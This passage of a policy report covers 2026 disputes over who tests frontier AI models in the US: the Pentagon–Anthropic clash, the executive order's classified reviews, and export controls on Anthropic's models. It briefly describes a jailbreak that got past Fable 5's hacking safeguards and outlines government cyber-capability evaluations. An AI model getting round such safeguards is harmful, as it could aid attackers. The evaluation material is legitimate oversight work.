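Outsiders could not have made this correction if the report had been classified, but they still could not repeat the tests that the center kept private. A secretary who wants American companies to win also has an interest in how the center chooses and presents its comparisons. The center is supposed to judge American models impartially while helping American industry prevail abroad. This conflict is milder than the AEC's, because CAISI does not license anything.

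### Who would lead, and who would see the results

Under both presidents, the civilian center worked on national security. Its remit included hacking and weapons from the beginning, and the NSA was a partner by 2024. Officials who later wanted a larger role for the intelligence agencies could not plausibly say that civilians had neglected these subjects. Their stronger argument was that the most important tests required classified information. Supporters of the center could answer that the 2024 arrangement already assigned classified hacking tests to the NSA, while civilians dealt with the companies and collected the results. The disagreement that followed was mainly about who should lead and how much the public should learn.

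Biden had made that arrangement by presidential instruction, so a successor could end it the same way. Trump did so in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25. He addressed it to the secretaries of war, energy and the treasury and to the heads of the intelligence agencies, among others, but not to the secretary of commerce. The new memorandum deals mainly with how military and intelligence agencies should use AI themselves, which partly explains the omission. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), officials likewise focused on use, criticizing Biden's version for burdening AI adoption and encouraging dependence on single suppliers. The center kept the mandate Lutnick had given it, but other agencies no longer had a presidential order to send it their test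 results.

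## The dispute over who tests frontier models, early 2026

The NIST center tested AI models for the whole government, while the Pentagon bought them for its own use. In February 2026 the Pentagon publicly disagreed with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over limits on military use of the company's models. Two months later Anthropic announced a model so good at hacking that some national security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to examine new models before release. The Commerce Department, which already ran such tests, resisted.

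### The Pentagon as a customer

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms of use let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people without a human decision. In one of the lawsuits that followed, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

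In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every AI supplier. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes his instruction to add the wording to contracts within 180 days. Hegseth also wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", AI behavior that does not fully match what people intend.

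Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law did not account for how much AI could reveal about Americans through surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

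Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from and the second that its product was essential.

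Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defense. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, complied within days. Yet on March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

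OpenAI soon announced its own Pentagon contract, which it said excluded mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, questions how OpenAI could enforce these limits. OpenAI said its remedy would be to terminate the contract, which would be drastic for a supplier and might come long after the violation.

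### Two lawsuits, two answers

Hegseth based the designation on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
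| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no sound basis for expecting sabotage | Anthropic might restrict functions that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized, whatever its motive |

Lin relied heavily on the government's concessions. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government abandoned the claim that the company had hidden access to installed models. It also accepted that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. The government was left with its distrust of Anthropic, which officials attributed partly to the company's hostility in the press. Lin ruled that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process.

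The D.C. Circuit judges deferred more to the Pentagon. In April they refused to suspend the designation, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That opacity is a good reason for caution about AI in general, but it does not distinguish Anthropic from the companies the Pentagon kept.

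In the September opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He read the 2018 law as requiring no hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive subversion. The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that any contractor with openly stated license terms could now qualify as a risk. CCIA filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but Henderson raised much the same objection.

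The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, although Lin held the government-wide ban unlawful. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

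The administration was divided. In late August KEYT reported that Anthropic had worked closely with the White House during the litigation and that Trump no longer considered the company a security threat. In early September Michael insisted the designation stood, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had commented on the company's status. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) treated the exchange as evidence of a split between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

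### When the buyer is also the overseer

The quarrel gave opponents of military oversight a concrete example of a conflict of interest. The Pentagon wanted models with fewer limits and had punished a company for insisting on two limits. The NSA is part of the same department, so if it tested models on the public's behalf, Hegseth would be responsible both for buying the models and for the agency that reported their dangers.

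Military control of testing could distort oversight in several ways. Testers might play down a weakness in a model that commanders already relied on. In June 2026 a Pentagon official stated under oath that a government version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran (*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Just Security, 2026). Testers might also treat a safeguard as a defect because it obstructed a military user. A company negotiating a military contract might drop its conditions if the military could also delay its next product.

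In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said that when the government regulates through contracts, the agency that negotiates a contract gains enormous power, and the contract's terms effectively become the administration's policy. Having that agency also test the models would add to its power. Secrecy makes the conflict harder to detect. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a critique of the order issued that June, asks who would learn what the NSA's evaluations concluded.

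None of this proves that the NSA has ever skewed a test result. A buyer also has a good reason to look for faults, because its own people may suffer when a product fails. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before approving it for military use. But a buyer mainly needs to know whether a model works for its own purposes, and has less reason to investigate whether the public version would help an amateur make a biological weapon.

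The Commerce Department also had a conflict of interest, because it both tested and promoted American AI, but it had not tried to remove safety limits from a supplier's contract.

#### Who should set military limits

Defenders of the Pentagon replied that elected governments, not vendors, should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that unelected technology executives would not determine the fate of the armed forces. According to an unnamed person cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael held that the government should have the final say over how the technology is used. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued for the America First Policy Institute that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful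 military uses.

This argument is serious because if every supplier could forbid lawful uses of its product, private companies that voters cannot remove would be making part of the country's defense policy. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He claimed only that a company may decline to sell a product for work the product cannot do safely. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose among them.

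The reply also leaves open which part of the elected government should set the limits. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarizes an article in which Daniel Castro named the executive branch, the vendors and Congress as candidates. A letter to congressional committees, reported in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), argued that protecting constitutional rights was Congress's job and that Americans should not have to depend on a company for it. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, blamed the dispute on the lack of clear legal limits on AI in lethal weapons (Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026)).

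Slotkin and other senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June. Hers would prohibit certain uses and require AI systems that use force to make no more errors than trained human operators. Several of the bills require rigorous testing, but Just Security points out that the broadest provisions do not always specify who should do it. Congress could therefore settle what the military may do with AI without deciding who tests it. An elected government can reject a vendor's limits on military use and still assign public testing to an agency that does not buy weapons.

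### Why Mythos changed the argument

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company let about 40 organizations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across every major operating system and web browser.

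Other models could do some of this work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 270 flaws with help from Mythos and other models. Uren (2026) recounts in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* that Mozilla had also found an impressive number with an older version of Claude, and that it gave much of the credit to the software it had built to direct the models. Mythos was therefore part of a broader advance, and later models from other companies could raise the same concern.

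A model with these skills was both a danger and an opportunity for national security officials. A defender who finds an unknown flaw first can repair it, but a criminal can use it to steal and a spy can use it to get into the system. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, so it had two reasons to want early access.

The NSA was testing Mythos by mid-May, according to several unnamed people cited in Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Amodei had met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on the model. So the government was seeking Anthropic's help with a highly sensitive technology while defending in court its decision to treat the company as a threat.

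### The contest of April and May

The NIST center changed directors that April. The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the switch came while Burns was still completing the hiring process, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* says officials reportedly pushed him out after four days on the job.

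Commerce confirmed Fall's selection but gave no reason for dropping Burns. His time at Anthropic is a plausible explanation, given the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but no official has confirmed it. Whatever the reason, the change showed how easily political appointees could replace the head of a center that Congress had never established by law.

On May 5 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release and to conduct related research. Commerce said it had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The center now had access to models from five of the leading American developers, including the one that the Pentagon had blacklisted. Fall said that independent measurement was essential to understanding what frontier AI meant for national security.

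Three days later the center took the announcement off its website. According to Uren, the Washington Post's unnamed sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. The Next Web reported that staff received no explanation for the instruction. The removal is public record, but only anonymous accounts support the reported motive. There is no sign that the agreements themselves ended.

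The Post described the larger struggle on May 11. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, cited two people familiar with the matter who described an administration sharply split over giving the intelligence agencies a larger role in evaluating models. They spoke anonymously because the plan was not public. One person called the contest between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight". The phrase spread widely, though it came from a single unnamed source.

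The National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates cybersecurity policy, had proposed a large evaluation center within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That office is outside the defense department, so the plan would have avoided putting Hegseth in charge of both buying and testing frontier models. It would not have completely removed the conflict of interest, because the intelligence agencies also use these models and benefit from their hacking capabilities.

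Commerce officials objected that companies would be less willing to cooperate with an intelligence agency. They also warned that other countries would see safety tests as a tool of American power. The Next Web reported these arguments without naming the officials.

A third group, pro-industry aides, worried that almost any review would slow American companies down. Politico reported in early May that administration officials were considering government vetting of new models, but by the end of that week they were backing away from tighter rules.

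Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21. The draft would have given the NIST center a formal mandate and created reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful models, according to The Next Web. He canceled the ceremony at the last minute, saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI. The dispute between Commerce and the intelligence agencies remained unresolved, and the government still had no agreed procedure for examining the next model like Mythos.

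### The case for the intelligence agencies

Supporters of the intelligence agencies could argue that the most urgent danger was hacking and the government's best hackers worked at the NSA. Biden had already assigned the agency the classified hacking tests in 2024. Its staff knew which weaknesses foreign governments were looking for and how real attacks unfolded. Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools.

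Intelligence agencies also have secure buildings and networks where testers can use secret information without exposing it. Companies can take part in the testing if their staff and facilities have clearances. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon after 18 months of vetting.

The agencies still needed more computing power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing unnamed current and former officials, reported on May 23 that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for the advanced chips that spy agencies needed to make full use of the latest models. The approval showed how seriously the White House took the agencies' role.

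The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, later warned that a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could reduce the agency's capacity to coordinate testing. The NSA's mission also forces it to choose, whenever a model finds a valuable software flaw, between telling the software's maker, which protects the public, and keeping the flaw secret, which may help American spies.

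### The case for Commerce

The Commerce Department already had a center whose staff had been testing models with developers since 2024, and the May agreements brought in three more companies. Moving the work would take time and probably mean losing some experienced people, just as models were improving quickly.

The department's most distinctive argument was about trust, because its agreements with developers were voluntary. After February, a company had reason to fear that it could lose business across the government if it disagreed with one part of the national security establishment. But Anthropic continued to share Mythos with federal agencies while suing the Pentagon, so the claim that companies would refuse to work with intelligence officials is too strong, though they might share less or share later.

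Commerce could also point to dangers outside the NSA's specialty in codebreaking. AI companies worry, for example, that their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. But the NIST center had gaps too, and relied on the Energy Department for nuclear expertise.

The center's record gave its critics some evidence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared it with Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and a related model, Fable, listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The documents may omit some of the center's work, but they give little support to a claim that it led the world. The episodes of April and May also weakened any suggestion that a civilian agency would be safe from political pressure.

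### A role for both

Uren, a cybersecurity writer who formerly worked at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, concluded that the government should use the intelligence agencies' expertise wherever they had it but should not give them full control of model testing, because no single agency knew enough about every danger. Himes likewise wanted Commerce to have a role alongside the NSA.

This is the most convincing position on expertise, because each side's strengths made up for the other's weaknesses, but it does not settle who should lead. The lead agency would choose which dangers to investigate first, deal with the companies and decide how much to publish, and a partner with no formal power might have little influence over any of this.

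Britain keeps testing under civilian leadership while drawing on intelligence expertise. Its AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers but works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as its interim director.

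## The executive order of June 2026 and its classified reviews

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, twelve days after canceling the first signing ceremony. He told the Treasury, the defense department and Homeland Security to design voluntary reviews of frontier models in consultation with the Commerce Department, whose NIST center had been testing models since 2024. Ten days later, Commerce used a separate legal power to restrict two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them worldwide. After that, developers could not be sure what would happen if they declined a voluntary review.

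### Who leads and who advises

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, required the secretaries of the treasury, war and homeland security to produce the reviews within 60 days and to consult other officials. The secretary of war was to act through the director of the NSA, and the secretary of homeland security through the director of CISA.

| Task under section 3 | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
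|---|---|---|
| Develop classified tests of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; the secretary of commerce, through the director of NIST |
| Determine which models are "covered" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, director of CISA, others from the defense department as appropriate |
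| Design the voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same officials as for the tests |
| Choose the trusted partners that get early access | Developers and the government together | Nobody named |

Reports that the order gives the NIST center no role are mostly accurate. The order never names the center and does not list Commerce among the officials the NSA director must consult before ruling on a model. But Commerce has a say in designing the tests and the framework through NIST, the center's parent agency.

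The drafting history may explain some of the confusion. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft left the secretary of commerce out of the chain of consultation, and the White House added him before Trump signed. This is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's report that the draft would have given the center a formal mandate, unless more than one draft was circulating.

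Commerce's consulting role is weak because it lacks the right Congress gave the armed forces in 1946 to appeal to the president when the AEC ignored their advice. In an annotated copy of the order from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Daniel Remler called it "a mystery" that the NIST center was not at least a co-lead, given its experience. He also doubted that giving an intelligence agency the central role would reassure allies thinking of adopting American technology.

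The need to handle secrets does not fully explain the choice. NIST had announced in May that the center's agreements with developers supported testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across the government could take part. The NSA could have supplied the secret tests while the center kept the lead.

### How a model becomes "covered"

The three departments first develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack, and they then need a threshold. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development passes the threshold, and the NSA director decides. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or both, but most accounts assume that the director at least decides which models qualify.

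Biden's 2023 rule was based on the amount of computing used to train a model, so a company could tell from its own records whether the rule applied. Under Trump's order, a company cannot tell because the test is secret. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so it can decide not to share any.

James Sanders, another of the CNAS commentators, wrote that a fixed threshold of this kind will cover more and more models as other developers catch up, while a rising one will cover only the most advanced models, even though older ones will be no less dangerous. A secret process gives officials more room to adjust, he wrote, but outsiders have to trust them to do it properly. He also noted that the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

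There is no procedure for settling disagreements. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that a developer could neither see nor contest the benchmark. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The label creates no legal duty by itself, but a company would find it awkward to release a model that the NSA had classed as unusually good at hacking without letting the government look at it first.

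### Thirty days, if the company agrees

A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News stories often described this as a month before public release, but the public might wait much longer. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some in the industry had wanted 14.

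The government must protect the developer's intellectual property and guard against theft by insiders. These protections matter because the review itself creates risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

The framework applies to models that a company plans to release. Companies also use their models internally, often for research on the next ones, and Sanders suggested that reviewing only releases could encourage them to keep more of their most capable systems in-house.

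The order imposes no fine, delay or ban on a company that declines to take part. Trump expressly ruled out using section 3 to require licensing or preclearance, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the reviews will miss dangerous models if major developers stay out. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the CNAS technology program, thought the voluntary arrangement could work for a time, but he found it untenable to let a few companies decide whether the government would see "the equivalent of cyber weapons" before the public did.

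His colleague Caleb Withers doubted that developers would feel free to refuse, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic over its contract terms. Both could be right, because a company with large federal contracts would be reluctant to say no, while one with none could ignore the program.

### A second instruction to the NSA

On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption, with a series of deadlines for the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies.

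Trump told these agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The agencies must still ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable and operate within the law. Trump also told agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A supplier that insisted on limits like Anthropic's could lose its contracts under that rule.

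Within one week, the NSA became responsible for deciding which models were dangerous enough for special review and was instructed to get the best models into use quickly. These tasks are compatible when testers and users both want early access, but they conflict when a review finds a reason to wait.

### The halt in publication

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that administration officials had told the NIST center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, and the Journal saw the order as a victory for him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing.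 The center would continue testing and share its findings inside the government. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked that the center work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. Budd also wrote that the order let the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers. That reading is doubtful because the sharing clause appears among the duties of all three lead departments.

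The center resumed at least some publishing three weeks later. On July 17 CAISI (2026) released an assessment, completed on July 8, of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On July 23 it released a joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute on another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST did not explain the resumption in either announcement, so it is unclear whether Budd's letter had any effect.

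The center's detailed public reports on American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, date from 2024. The evaluations of named models that NIST lists since the center was renamed in June 2025 are all of Chinese systems. The pause in June therefore briefly cut off public information about foreign models, but detailed public reports on new American models had already stopped under civilian management. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic never guaranteed such reports.

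### What secrecy protects

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test problems. Anyone who read a benchmark based on the NSA's knowledge of real attacks could learn how to carry them out. Publishing any unrepaired flaws it included would put the affected systems at risk. Developers could also train their models on published problems, which would make a good score less meaningful. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* accepts that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable because readers could learn real attacks from the benchmark.

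It is harder to decide whether scores should be secret. A criminal could use a public ranking to choose a model, and a report on weak safeguards to decide where to start. But the companies publish hacking scores themselves, and Sanders noted that evaluators routinely publish results and methods while keeping the questions secret.

The Kimi K3 report shows how much a government can safely disclose. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers describe two trials:

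- **Exploiting known flaws.** The testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In the most serious outcome, an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi never achieved this, while the most capable models managed it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.
- **Attacking a network.** The model tried to work through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

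The testers explained that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a path deliberately left for the attacker, so the results could exaggerate the danger to a well-defended company. Readers could see how far behind Kimi was and how far to trust the comparison, and the published details would not help anyone break into a computer. But the written findings do not name the American models used for comparison, so even this report adds little to the record on them.

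Secrecy also protects officials from scrutiny. Customers cannot learn which tests a model underwent, what counted as passing or how it compared with a rival. Small developers cannot tell whether the rules apply to them. If the government treated two companies differently, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was the companies' models or their politics.

Other routes only partly make up for this. Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, but the order does not require the agencies to report to them. Auditors with security clearances could check the tests if the agencies cooperated. Freedom of information requests are unlikely to help, because the law exempts properly classified records.

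Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, suggested a reasonable compromise on August 3, when they asked the administration for an unclassified account of the framework within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know how officials would decide that a model was a security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. Answering these questions would not reveal any test problems, so the need to protect the benchmark is a good reason to classify the benchmark itself but not the procedure around it.

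### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, only to trusted organizations. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone.

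According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the specific danger. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says Amazon reportedly discovered the jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, the user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

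Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem. But the government published no evidence of its own, so outsiders could not judge whether the jailbreak justified withdrawing a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic said it wanted a law giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts.

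#### A disputed legal basis

The Commerce Department's export control office can immediately require a license for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter, without first announcing a rule or inviting comments. The office had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lawfare describes the Anthropic case as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

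The legal question was whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the exporter "releases" the technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's question probably does not release a model, because the user never sees its numerical weights or code. Regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. But the rules exclude finished software from this kind of export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

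The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter's controls applied to foreigners from every country. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing partly that access is not an export. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

#### Who made the decision

Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and his department held the legal power. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to Trump, including Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence. Chris Fall, the director of the NIST center, was briefed on the model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Their findings appear to have had little influence,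 although the staff worked in the department that issued the order.

The Commerce Department is a civilian agency, and in the spring it had told the White House that companies would trust it more than they trusted intelligence agencies. In June it removed a commercial product by confidential letter, without warning or published evidence, on a legal theory that specialists found strained. Civilian control did not make the use of this power restrained or open. Anthropic objected to the lack of a fair procedure, and it would have made the same objection if the letter had come from the Pentagon.

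The restrictions also hurt the government. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, as Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported later that summer.

#### The way back

In late June Lutnick sent a second letter. He had decided that the safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The exemption covered a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bessent and Wiles had pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access.

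The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had built a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts, and users regained access to Fable on July 1. Trump's June 2 order had disclaimed any power to require approval, but within a month Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. He also reportedly recorded the company's promises to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity and collaborate on future releases.

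### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned a normal launch for GPT-5.6, a series of three models led by one called Sol, but on June 26 it released them first to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. TechSpot (2026), citing The Information, reported that the request followed concerns at the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser. The administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models.

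Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved customers one by one, and The Information reported that Sam Altman told his staff much the same. Needing approval for each customer comes close to licensing, which goes well beyond the courtesy of telling officials who the customers are. The two press reports point to approval, and OpenAI had reasons to describe the arrangement more mildly.

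OpenAI published its own view of the danger, reporting that in tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. The company accepted the delay as the quickest way to a full release and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the models that month.

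The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing supports this, since OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after Commerce's letter, but it is not conclusive. OpenAI was also helping the administration design the new framework and had its own interest in a cautious launch. Still, officials were already deciding who could use a model before the 60 days for writing the framework had run out and before they had finished its rules for reviewing models.

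In his article, Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly that a president can use this power in secret. Officials could give early access to a favored company or political organization and deny it to a rival, and the public might never find out.

### Why the NIST center was on the margin

The center was weak in almost every respect except technical ability, which few people questioned. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, and Transformer reports that many in Washington regard its staff as some of the government's best.

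The center's funding for 2026 is about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology. Britain's institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The American companies that the center tests spend far more than $15 million on a single model.

The center also still had no basis in statute, so neither the companies nor the rest of the government had to act on its findings. A larger budget would pay for better tests but would not change this. British testers have more influence with no more legal power, partly because their institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

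The order did not permanently exclude the center. The Financial Times reported around the beginning of July that both the center and the NSA would play "a crucial role in setting and monitoring the standards" for approving models, according to the Center for AI Safety. A consulted agency with good testers can still have a lot of influence if the lead agencies need its help, but only as long as they choose to consult it.

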